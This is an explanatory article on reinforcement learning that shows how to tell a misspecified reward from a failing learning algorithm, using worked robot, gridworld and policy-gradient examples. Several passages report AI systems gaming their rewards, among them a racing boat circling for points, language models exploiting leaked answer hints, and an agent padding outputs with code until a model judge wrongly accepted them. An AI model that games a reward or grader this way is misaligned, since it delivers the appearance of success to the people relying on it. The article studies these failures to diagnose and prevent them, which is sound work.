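# Telling a biased learning algorithm from a misspecified reward in reinforcement learning

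## How a reward becomes behaviour, and where the process can fail

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers first used the method mostly for games and robot control. It is now also a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

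Trained agents sometimes do things that nobody wanted. One possible cause is a reward function that scores the wrong behaviour highest, in which case a better learning algorithm makes the problem worse. Another is a learning algorithm that pushes the agent away from the highest-scoring behaviour, which can happen even when the reward function is sound. Both faults can produce the same behaviour, but they need very different fixes.

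### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction in a warehouse. The junction is a *state*, a situation in which the agent must choose between *actions*. If the robot turns left, it rolls into a charging dock, earns 4 points and the episode ends. If it turns right, it enters a corridor and earns nothing, then reaches the customer on the next step and earns 10 points for delivering the parcel. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Before training, the robot turns left or right with equal probability.

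The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a path, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, turning left returns 4 and turning right returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under the current policy, so the junction has a value of 6.5, halfway between 4 and 9. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state, which is +2.5 for turning right and −2.5 for turning left.

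For a language model, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that it makes more sense to treat the whole answer as one action, since the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete.

### From the designer's wish to the learned policy

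There are four steps between what the designer wants and what the robot does, and a fault at any of them can leave the robot in the dock with the parcel undelivered.

The designer first has to express the goal as a *written reward*, the reward function that training uses. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets the docking bonus to 12 instead of 4. Docking now returns 12 and delivery returns 9, so a perfect learner will dock instead of delivering. This is *reward misspecification*, where the written reward ranks some unwanted behaviour at or above the intended behaviour.

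The written reward then goes into an *objective*, the quantity that training is supposed to maximise. The objective also includes other terms, such as the discount factor γ or, for many language models, a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. These terms can change the ranking too. With the docking bonus back at 4, lowering γ to 0.3 makes delivery worth only 3, so the robot parks again without any change to the points.

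The next stage is the *estimator*, the formula that turns sampled experience into a value estimate or a policy update. Many estimators use the sampled reward for one step and a learned value function, usually a neural network, to estimate the rewards after that. If the network cannot tell the corridor from four identical-looking dead ends worth 0, and the robot visits all five equally often, its estimate for the corridor will settle on their average, 2, instead of the correct value, 10. Turning right then seems to be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than 4. More visits do not help, because the average stays at 2.

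Finally, the updates have to produce a policy, which can turn out badly because of noise, too little exploration, a network that is too small or a programming error.

An observer who sees only the parked robot will probably suspect the docking bonus. That is correct in the first case but wrong in the third, as comparing the written reward for delivery (9) with that for parking (4) shows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction using a suite of small test environments, each with a performance function that is separate from the reward and hidden from the agent. It classes a safety problem as one of specification if the two functions differ, and as one of robustness if they agree but the agent still does badly.

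### The policy gradient, bias and variance

The algorithms that matter most below are *policy-gradient* methods. They treat the policy as a function π with adjustable parameters θ, the weights of a neural network, and climb the slope of the expected return J(θ). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the slope in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

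E is the average over the episodes that the current policy produces, and s and a are the state and action at step t. The factor with the logarithm is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The advantage A sets the sign and size of this change, so actions that did better than average become more likely and the others less likely.

In practice an algorithm averages over a limited batch of episodes and uses an estimate in place of A. Subtracting a *baseline*, any number that depends on the state but not on the action, from that estimate leaves the average slope unchanged, because action probabilities sum to one and an equal push on all actions cancels out. A good baseline reduces *variance*, which is how much the estimated slope varies from one batch to the next. Lambert attributes this variance to the small number of episodes behind each update, and it gets worse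 when rewards are sparse.

Variance shrinks as the samples pile up. *Bias* is the error that would remain with unlimited samples, like the corridor's value of 2.

Algorithms often accept some bias to get less variance. The usual tool is generalised advantage estimation, which has a dial λ running from 0 to 1. It starts from the one-step surprise, the gap between what the value function V predicted and what came next, and adds later surprises with shrinking weights:

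$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), setting λ to 1 introduces no bias, however inaccurate V is, but gives high variance because the estimate then depends on the full sequence of actual rewards. Setting λ to 0 typically gives much lower variance but introduces bias unless V is correct.

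For the robot with the muddled value network, the estimated return of turning right is 1.8 + 7.2λ, against 4 for turning left. When λ is below about 0.31, the update pushes the robot into the dock. When λ is 0.5, the estimate is 5.4, which is below the true 9 but above 4, so the update pushes the robot towards the customer, though more weakly than it should. The estimator is biased in both cases, but the bias teaches the wrong behaviour only in the first.

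Ahmadian and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward it reached fell steadily as λ fell. They argue that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so there is little variance to remove and accepting bias to remove it brings no benefit. The experiment covers one dataset and one family of models, and it measures the reward model's score rather than human opinion. That score is the relevant measure here because it shows that the choice of estimator changes how much of the written reward a model collects.

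A constant factor on the whole update is a much milder thing than a bias of this sort. Doubling every term doubles the length of the step and leaves its direction alone, which is what doubling the learning rate would do, and engineers tune the learning rate anyway. (The factor does have to multiply every term. Doubling the advantages beside an unchanged KL penalty shifts the balance between the two, and an enormous factor will wreck training as surely as an enormous learning rate.)

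Tuning the step size does not correct an error in the update's direction. A small step raises the expected return if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true gradient, and lowers it if the angle is larger. In the second case, more data and longer training make the policy worse. The angle can also change during training. The true gradient shrinks towards zero near the best policy, so a bias that was too small to matter at the start may come to dominate the update.

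### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Three policy-gradient algorithms come up again and again in work on language models. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which takes several update steps on the same batch of data and needs some way to stop them from going too far. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For each action PPO maximises

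$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. Take ε at 0.2, the value the paper suggests, and an action that had probability 0.5. If its advantage is positive, it gets no further push from this batch once its probability has passed 0.6. If its advantage is negative, the push stops below 0.4. When the probability has moved the wrong way, the update applies in full. For the advantage itself PPO uses the λ formula above, with a learned value network that, for language models, is an additional copy of the model.

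RLOO and GRPO do without a value network. They sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them with one another. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, takes each answer's reward and subtracts the mean reward of the *other* answers. For answer i out of K:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Leaving the answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimator unbiased. GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

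$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

GRPO normally keeps PPO's clipping, and every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

Mathematics problems are a convenient example because a program can check the final answer against a known solution and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the driving force behind recent reasoning models. Suppose a model writes four answers and one is correct. RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each of the others −0.33, while GRPO gives about 1.73 and −0.58.

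Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's values would be 0.75 and −0.25. Lambert shows that multiplying such values by K/(K−1), here 4/3, always gives RLOO's values, so the difference is harmless scaling. The standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it does not scale the whole update by one constant.

### Specification gaming and hackable rewards

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), is the standard account of agents that exploit their reward. It defines specification gaming, also commonly called *reward hacking*, as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a simulated boat in a racing game received extra points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

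Their other main example is a robot arm that should have stacked a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red brick's underside, and the arm flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. If the two bricks are equally tall, the underside of a flipped brick is about as high as that of a stacked one, so flipping probably earned nearly as much reward as stacking and was easier to find. The definition of misspecification therefore has to cover ties in reward between intended and unintended behaviour.

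Krakovna and colleagues write that such behaviours come from misspecification of the task, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". This is right when the reward really does favour the odd behaviour, but in a new case someone first has to establish that it does. Their post also warns that a bad reward can look fine when the algorithm is poor, because a poor algorithm may miss the loophole that a very good one would find and so land closer to what the designer wanted.

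Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose a household robot's owner cares equally about cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the written reward counts only the attic. Under the written reward, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would score them 1 and 2, which reverses the order, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists and the pair is unhackable. The written reward is still misspecified in the sense used here, because cleaning all three rooms scores the same as skipping the kitchen, though the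 owner prefers all three.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward scores every policy equally. Finding that a reward is hackable therefore does little to explain why a particular agent went wrong. Hackability is defined without reference to a learning algorithm, and it means only that a change of policy *could* raise one score while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues also note that in some well-known examples of reward hacking, the agent's behaviour was not optimal under the reward it was hacking.

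### Other learning failures

*Learning failure* means not reaching high written reward. Estimator bias can cause it, and so can noise. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO with neither clipping nor a penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks. On one of them, a running figure called HalfCheetah, the agent finished worse than the random policy it had started from, although the clipped version learned successfully from the same reward. Oversized steps on noisy estimates can cause this even when the estimates are unbiased.

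Poor exploration is easy to mistake for bias. If the warehouse robot happens to turn left in all its early episodes, it may keep turning left and never discover the 10 points, even if its estimator is exactly right about every episode it has seen. To guard against this, PPO's objective can include an entropy bonus, a small term that favours a varied policy. Limited capacity means that the policy network cannot represent the highest-scoring behaviour, whatever updates it receives. A bug makes the code compute something other than the formula on paper, for instance by flipping a sign, so checking the mathematics will not reveal it.

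Goal misgeneralisation differs from all of these failures because the reward is correct and the agent earns it in training, but the goal it learned fails in new situations.

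## Scoring the intended behaviour under the written reward

The simplest way to tell a bad reward from a failed learner is to compute the return of the designer's intended behaviour under the written reward and compare it with the trained agent's return. This usually takes some evaluation runs and no retraining. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that when the reward is itself learned from data, it is also often unclear after a failed run whether the reward or the learner is at fault.

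### Ng's helicopter

In his Stanford lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Andrew Ng explains the test with an autonomous helicopter. Engineers build a simulator, choose a cost function J (the squared distance between where the helicopter is and where it should be), and use reinforcement learning in the simulator to find the controller that minimizes J. This controller flies much worse than a human pilot. The engineers need to know whether to improve the simulator, the cost function or the algorithm.

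Ng starts from three assumptions: the simulator is accurate, the algorithm minimises the cost function J, and minimising J amounts to flying well. If all three were true, the learned controller would fly the helicopter well, so when it flies badly, at least one is false. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is the problem. If it flies badly in simulation too, the engineers compute the human pilot's cost under J. If the human's cost is lower than the controller's, the algorithm failed to find a lower-cost way of flying. If the human's cost is equal or higher, the cost function is wrong, because it does not favour the human's better flying.

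*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to any system that scores possible outputs and searches for the best one. Suppose a speech recogniser writes "I love robots" when the speaker said "I love machine learning". If the scoring function gives the correct sentence the higher score, the search failed. Otherwise the scoring function is wrong. Ng recommends repeating the comparison for many errors and counting how many come from each cause. If 95% come from the scoring function, a better search can remove only about 5% of the errors. A language model may likewise fail on some prompts because of the reward and on others because of the training.

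The reference behaviour does not have to be optimal. In Ng's later version of the example, where the helicopter must land with its engine off, the pilot's landing only has to be better than the controller's.

### What each outcome proves

R is the return under the written reward, π_ref is the intended behaviour and π̂ is the learned policy. If R(π_ref) is greater than R(π̂), the learner has failed to maximise the written reward, and its return is below the maximum by at least the difference.

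That result does not show that the reward is correctly specified. Suppose the warehouse robot parks for 4 points when delivery is worth 9, but the written reward also gives 3 points each time the robot scans a parcel. A robot that scanned the same parcel forever would earn 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. The parked robot has not discovered this. Its engineers will see that it scored 4 when delivery would have scored 9, correctly conclude that the learner failed, and improve the learner until it scans the same parcel repeatedly instead of delivering it.

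If R(π_ref) is no greater than R(π̂), the reward is misspecified, because it ranks a worse behaviour at least as high as a better one. This happened with the racing boat that circled the same green blocks. According to OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, so a failure to collect points can't explain why it never finished the race.

The learner may also be faulty even when the test indicates a misspecified reward, as it does when the docking bonus is 12 and parking outscores delivery. If the value network also cannot distinguish the corridor from four dead ends, lowering the bonus to 4 will not get the parcel delivered, because a one-step estimator will still estimate the value of turning right as 1.8.

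Comparing against a mediocre reference also leaves it uncertain whether the reward scores the best behaviour highest. The boat's score shows that circling earns more than ordinary human racing, but an exceptional racer might outscore both. The reward would then misrank circling and ordinary racing while still giving the best behaviour the highest score.

| Result of the comparison | What it proves | What stays open |
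|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour scores higher | The learner failed to maximise the objective | Which part of training failed, and whether some untried bad policy scores higher still |
| The two score the same | The reward does not separate good from bad behaviour | Whether the learner is faulty too |
| Intended behaviour scores lower | The reward favours the worse behaviour | Whether the learner is faulty too, and whether a better reference would come out on top |
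| Intended behaviour matches the exact optimum, and the learned policy falls short | The reward is sound at the top, and the learner caused the loss | Which part of training failed |
| The verdict changes with the discount or a penalty | Those terms decide the ranking | Whether they belong to the specification |

### The specification gap and the learning gap

The comparison says which side has a fault but not how much each fault costs the designer. For that, let U be the value of a policy to the designer. Let π* be the policy with the highest U and π_R the policy with the highest written return. The loss then splits into two parts:

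$$U(\pi^*) - U(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{U(\pi^*) - U(\pi_R)}_{\text{specification gap}} + \underbrace{U(\pi_R) - U(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learning gap}}$$

The specification gap is what the designer would lose even with a perfect learner. It cannot be negative, since no policy has a higher U than π*. (If several policies tie for the highest written return, a cautious designer uses the worst of them as π_R.)

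The learning gap *can* be negative, because π_R has the highest written return, not the highest value to the designer. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the warehouse and anything else is worth 0. With the scanner loophole, π_R scans forever and is worth 0, so the specification gap is 10. A poorly trained robot that has never found the loophole and delivers half its parcels is worth 5, so the learning gap is −5. The warehouse loses 5 in total, and better training would raise that loss to 10.

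*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a closely related result about choosing the option that an imperfect score ranks highest. The loss is small if there is at least one good option that the score does not badly underestimate and no bad option that it greatly overestimates. A single large overestimate can cause a large loss, because an exact maximiser picks whichever option scores highest.

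*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows experimentally that a bad reward can go unnoticed when the learner is weak. In one simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the written reward measures average speed. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway did not have to slow down, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. Of the nine misspecified rewards tested in the paper, five led to a fall in true reward, and in four of those five the fall came suddenly at some level of capability. In a river-flying game, larger networks did better under both the written and the true reward, so greater capability does not expose every flaw.

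Language models show a similar pattern. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished training with a hacking rate of 0.08, while models from three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.45 to 0.50 in the same environment. Training time matters too. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used a mathematics task with hints that leaked the answer, and made some hints harder to decode, for example by replacing 12 with 3x3+3. Models took longer to exploit the harder hints, but all of them ended up with nearly full reward, so someone who stopped training early might have thought the reward was sound.

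Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploits in 0.6% of runs for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The two models differ in their whole post-training process, and Thaman calls the comparison observational. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as suggestive.

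### A gridworld with either fault

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, built a classroom example small enough that everything can be calculated exactly. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid from the top-left corner to a goal in the bottom-right corner. Two cells are walls and two are pits. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling into a pit, and either one ends the episode. It loses 0.1 points for any other move. The discount factor is 0.95.

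The quickest route to the goal takes eight moves, the first seven of which cost 0.1. The nearest pit is four moves away, with three costing 0.1. If the pit pays P points, the two routes return:

$$G_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6) + 10\,\gamma^7 \approx 6.38$$

$$G_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) + P\,\gamma^3 \approx -0.285 + 0.857P$$

They are equal when P is about 7.774, which is also the threshold Jueng found numerically. The goal is the better destination below this threshold, and the pit is better above it.

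The agent uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each cell. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next cell. It picks its move at random with probability 0.3, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

Jueng changed the pit reward from −10 to +5 and trained the agent for 600 episodes with each of ten random seeds. The agent ended up in a pit all ten times, even though the pit route returns about 4.0 and the goal route returns 6.38. Jueng also ran *value iteration*, which calculates the best possible return from every cell, and confirmed that the best policy still goes to the goal. Because value iteration takes every policy into account, it also rules out an undiscovered exploit, which scoring a single reference run cannot do.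 The agent's behaviour was therefore not specification gaming, though the pit's positive reward makes it look that way, and Jueng admits to having first misread it as reward hacking.

With the pit reward at +20, the pit route returns 16.86. Value iteration now selects this route, and the trained agent also took it with all ten seeds. The learning algorithm correctly optimised the written reward, so the error was in the reward.

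The learning gap and the specification gap separate the two cases cleanly. If the designer's U is the original reward, with −10 for a pit, the goal route is worth 6.38 and the pit route −8.86, so an agent that takes the pit route loses 15.24. This loss is entirely a learning gap when the written reward for a pit is +5, and entirely a specification gap when it is +20.

Jueng attributes the failure at +5 to poor exploration. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, and every training episode ended in a pit. The agent never collected the larger reward, so estimator bias was not the cause, though the scores would still have been 6.38 and 4.0 if it had been. On the unedited grid, the same algorithm found the best route even when all its training moves were random. More exploration is therefore the obvious remedy, but Jueng does not report trying it at +5.

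A learner can fail for many reasons besides a biased estimator. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, lists six common reasons a run fails: the data, the reward, the evaluation, the connections between software frameworks, the infrastructure and the configuration. It claims that almost nothing people blame on the algorithm is the algorithm's fault. That is a judgement from experience, not a measured rate, but it is a good reason to check for ordinary faults before suspecting the algorithm. For instance, if the starting model solves none of the problems or all of them, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. A reference answer can then outscore the trained model even if the estimator is unbiased. Retraining with a different estimator is a more direct test for bias.

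Discounting can change which route has the higher return. Without it, the goal route returns 9.3 and the pit route P − 0.3, so the threshold above which the pit is better rises to 9.6. If P is 9, the goal route is better without discounting (9.3 against 8.7), but the pit route is better when γ is 0.95 (7.43 against 6.38). An agent that enters this pit therefore maximises the discounted return but not the undiscounted one. Q-learning was maximising the discounted return, so that is the fair standard for judging the learner. Whether the designer's specification includes the discount is a separate question.

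### Finding a reference without an expert

Many tasks have no human demonstrator to copy, but a script can carry out the intended behaviour if the designer knows the steps. *Anchor* (2026) does this for 300 tasks in which language-model agents use business software. For each task, a script enters a precomputed best plan and the normal grading program scores the result. The scripted plans earned full reward on every task, and doing nothing earned zero on every task. The do-nothing run is useful because a grader that always gave full reward would also give it to the scripted plans.

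A planning program can compute the best behaviour if the rules of the environment are known. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) generates environments from known rules and finds reference policies using a formula, enumeration of the options, dynamic programming (working backwards from the end) or a numerical solver. It then runs many of these policies in the finished environment to check that they achieve the calculated result.

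For language models, the reference can be a known correct answer or one that an expert writes. Another option is to sample many answers from the starting model, have a person or a trusted checker choose the best one by the intended standard, and look up its written reward. Choosing the answer with the highest written reward instead could select the best exploit.

Another use for that kind of search is to look for bad behaviour that outscores the reference. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generates behaviour that a learned reward scores highly and asks a person to judge it before anyone deploys the agent. In a navigation task, this reduced how often the reward model mistook neutral or unsafe states for good ones.

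*CriticHack* (2026) describes a cheaper check for robots that learn from a visual reward model. It runs the starting policy, scores every run with the candidate reward, and compares the average scores of different outcomes, such as success and handling the wrong object. The comparison works because of how a KL penalty shapes the best policy. With a penalty of weight β, that policy multiplies the starting probability of each run by a factor proportional to exp(R/β). When β is large, the share p of wrong-object runs therefore changes by about

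$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p}{\beta}\left(\bar R_{\text{wrong}} - \bar R_{\text{all}}\right)$$

where the bars mean averages under the starting policy. Wrong-object runs become more common if they score above the overall average, even if successful runs score higher still. The check needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Across nine studies, the rewards that it flagged produced more wrong-object runs than training on the true reward did, and the others produced no more.

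None of these checks can guarantee that a reward is safe to optimise. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tests its grading program on reference actions and on altered copies of them. When its developers used an initial version of the grader as a training reward, an agent still learned to exploit it by filling its outputs with increasingly complex code until the language-model judge wrongly accepted them. Ordinary reference answers contain no such code, so a grader can score them correctly and still have this flaw. Skalse and colleagues add that an agent may not find the optimal policy and that its written reward may jump suddenly, so a loophole that goes unused for most of training may still matter.

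### Penalties and noisy scores

If the objective includes a penalty, it must be applied to both the intended behaviour and the learned policy. A KL penalty depends on probabilities, so the intended behaviour must be given as a policy, not just as one good answer. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.05 and an expert's answer gets a reward of 1. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the reference model gives each token a probability of about 0.55, a policy that always writes exactly this answer has a KL divergence of about 60. Its penalty is therefore about 3 and its total score about −2. A learned policy with an average reward of 0.3 and a divergence of 4 has a penalty of 0.2 and a total score of 0.1, so it scores higher despite its lower reward.

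Most of the expert's penalty is for using those exact words, which the designer does not care about. Choosing the best of 16 samples from the reference model keeps the penalty small. No answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the divergence is at most log 16, or 2.77, and the penalty is at most 0.14. If the chosen answers earn 0.8 on average, this policy scores at least 0.66, and the learned policy's score of 0.1 is a learning failure that the comparison with the expert's answer had hidden. Reporting the scores with and without the penalty is useful because a change of winner shows that the penalty decided the ranking.

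Returns also vary from one episode to the next. Let σ be the standard deviation of the return, assumed equal for both policies, and δ the difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of episodes per policy is roughly

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ at 3 and δ at 1, that means 144 episodes for each policy. Halving δ raises it to 576.

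Giving both policies the same starting conditions and random events can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. *PEGASUS* (2013), a policy search method, fixes its random numbers in advance and reuses them for every policy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that paired and independent runs both give the right difference on average, but pairing removes the variation that the two policies share. Pairing cuts the 144 episodes to about 29 if the policies' returns have a correlation of 0.8, but saves none if the returns are uncorrelated. For language models, using the same prompts for both policies is a simple form of pairing.

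These numbers apply to one trained policy. Showing that the *algorithm* tends to fail requires several training runs, because results vary with the random seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds for comparing two algorithms.

### Robot failures by perceived and true success

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, use similar logic to sort the failures of robots that learn from video. Their model, SOLE-R1, watches a robot and estimates its progress towards a goal such as "open the drawer", and this estimate is the robot's only reward. They tested it on 40 tasks alongside other reward models, including GPT-5 and Gemini. Robots succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini.

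For each task, Schroeder and colleagues plot *perceived success*, the highest progress that the reward model predicted, against *true success*, the highest reward under a trusted measure, averaging each over runs. They classify a failure as reward hacking if perceived success is high and true success is low, and as "signal-limited" if both are low. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly led to reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures were mostly signal-limited. In a manual review of 100 runs, GPT-5's most common error was detecting a success that had not happened (42% of its failures, against 9% for SOLE-R1). SOLE-R1 most often missed a brief contact or change of state (34%, against 14% for GPT-5). These percentages are rough because the review covered so few runs.

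High perceived success with low true success is good evidence that the reward is misspecified. If a failed run already scores near the top of the scale, a successful run can't score much higher.

Low scores on both measures are harder to interpret, because the plot does not show what a successful run would have scored. If SOLE-R1 would have scored such a run highly, the robot failed to find the reward. If SOLE-R1 would have failed to detect the drawer opening and given a low score, the reward was at fault. An engineer could find out which by guiding the robot through the task by hand and scoring the video with SOLE-R1.

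Schroeder and colleagues found that in many signal-limited failures the predicted reward correlated poorly with the true one, which suggests that the reward was at least partly the cause. Removing written reasoning from SOLE-R1's training led to more signal-limited failures, and training it only on expert videos led to more reward hacking. The robots' learning algorithm and its settings stayed the same throughout, so changes to the reward model were enough to increase either kind of failure.

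## Policy-gradient updates that point the wrong way

An agent can learn the worst possible policy even when its reward is correct, its value estimates are exact and there is no sampling noise. In the cases below, the update gives some states too much weight and others too little. This is harmful when states share parameters, as in a neural network, because a change that improves the agent's behavior in one state also alters its behavior in another.

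### The missing discount factor

The gradient of the expected discounted return contains the discount factor γ in two places:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \underbrace{\gamma^t}_{\text{outer factor}} Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Q_γ(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s. It contains the inner discount, which shrinks the rewards that arrive after step t. The outer factor shrinks step t's contribution to the gradient, because an action late in the episode affects only rewards that are heavily discounted when measured from the start. Replacing Q with the advantage leaves the average gradient unchanged.

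Most implementations keep the inner discount and drop the outer factor. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020, revised October 2026), Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight, including PPO, omit the outer factor, and only one of the original papers mentions this. Two of the papers wrongly present the shortened formula as the gradient of the discounted return.

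The omission makes no difference if γ is 1 or if the episode has a single step, as when a language model's whole answer counts as one action.

### Why the shortened update need not be a gradient

Without the outer factor, the update is no longer the gradient of the discounted return. Nota and Thomas prove that, in general, it is not the gradient of any other sensible objective either.

The proof uses the standard fact that, for a smooth function of two variables, the slope in the first direction changes with the second variable at the same rate as the slope in the second direction changes with the first. An update that breaks this symmetry is not the gradient of any function.

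The example they use has two states. In the first, action a₁ leads to the second state and a₂ ends the episode, both for no reward. In the second, a₁ earns 1 point, a₂ earns nothing, and either one ends the episode. Each state has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, which sets the probability of choosing a₁ there, p₁ or p₂, through the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected update has two components:

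$$F_1 = \gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2 \qquad\qquad F_2 = p_1\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

The true gradient would have a γ in F₂ as well, from the outer factor at step 1. The cross-derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial \theta_2} = \gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial \theta_1} = p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

which differ whenever γ is below 1. With γ at 0.9 and both probabilities at one half, they are 0.056 and 0.063.

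This is not harmful in itself. When γ is above 0, both components of the update are positive, so it still leads to the best policy in this example. The proof covers only the update summed over whole episodes from the current policy, with exact action values. It does not contradict the fact that PPO's clipped objective for one fixed batch of data has a gradient.

### An exact update that leads to the worst policy

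Nota and Thomas's other, more worrying result comes from an example in which γ is 0 and a single parameter θ sets the probability p of choosing a₁ in *every* state. The agent makes two choices that matter, the first of which determines only the first reward, while the second determines the next two.

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
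| Always a₂ | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

Each choice contributes p(1 − p) times the difference between Q for a₁ and Q for a₂. Because γ is 0, Q includes only the immediate reward. The first choice therefore contributes (1 + 1)p(1 − p), or 2p(1 − p), and the second contributes (−2 − 2)p(1 − p), or −4p(1 − p). The expected update is their sum:

$$F(\theta) = 2p(1-p) - 4p(1-p) = -2p(1-p)$$

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so each update makes a₁ less likely. Starting from p = 0.5 with a step size of 1, the first update moves θ from 0 to −0.5 and p to about 0.38. The expected total reward falls from 0 to about −24. Starting close to the best policy does not prevent this, since the update at p = 0.9 is still −0.18. If the step sizes sum to infinity, θ falls without limit and p goes to 0.

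The discounted return is 2p − 1 and the undiscounted return is 198p − 99, so both increase with p. The agent ends at p = 0, where the discounted return is −1 and the undiscounted return is −99. Nota and Thomas show that no policy of any kind does worse on either measure.

The faulty update gives the second choice full weight but values it only by its immediate reward. Restoring the outer factor would give that choice a weight of γ¹ = 0, leaving an update of 2p(1 − p), which points the right way. Setting γ to 1 would also work, because the second choice would then be credited with the 100 points and contribute 196p(1 − p).

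The intended behaviour, always choosing a₁, returns 1 with discounting and 99 without it, while the learned policy returns −1 and −99. The learner has therefore failed on both measures. Since 1 and 99 are the highest returns any policy can get, the reward has no undiscovered exploit.

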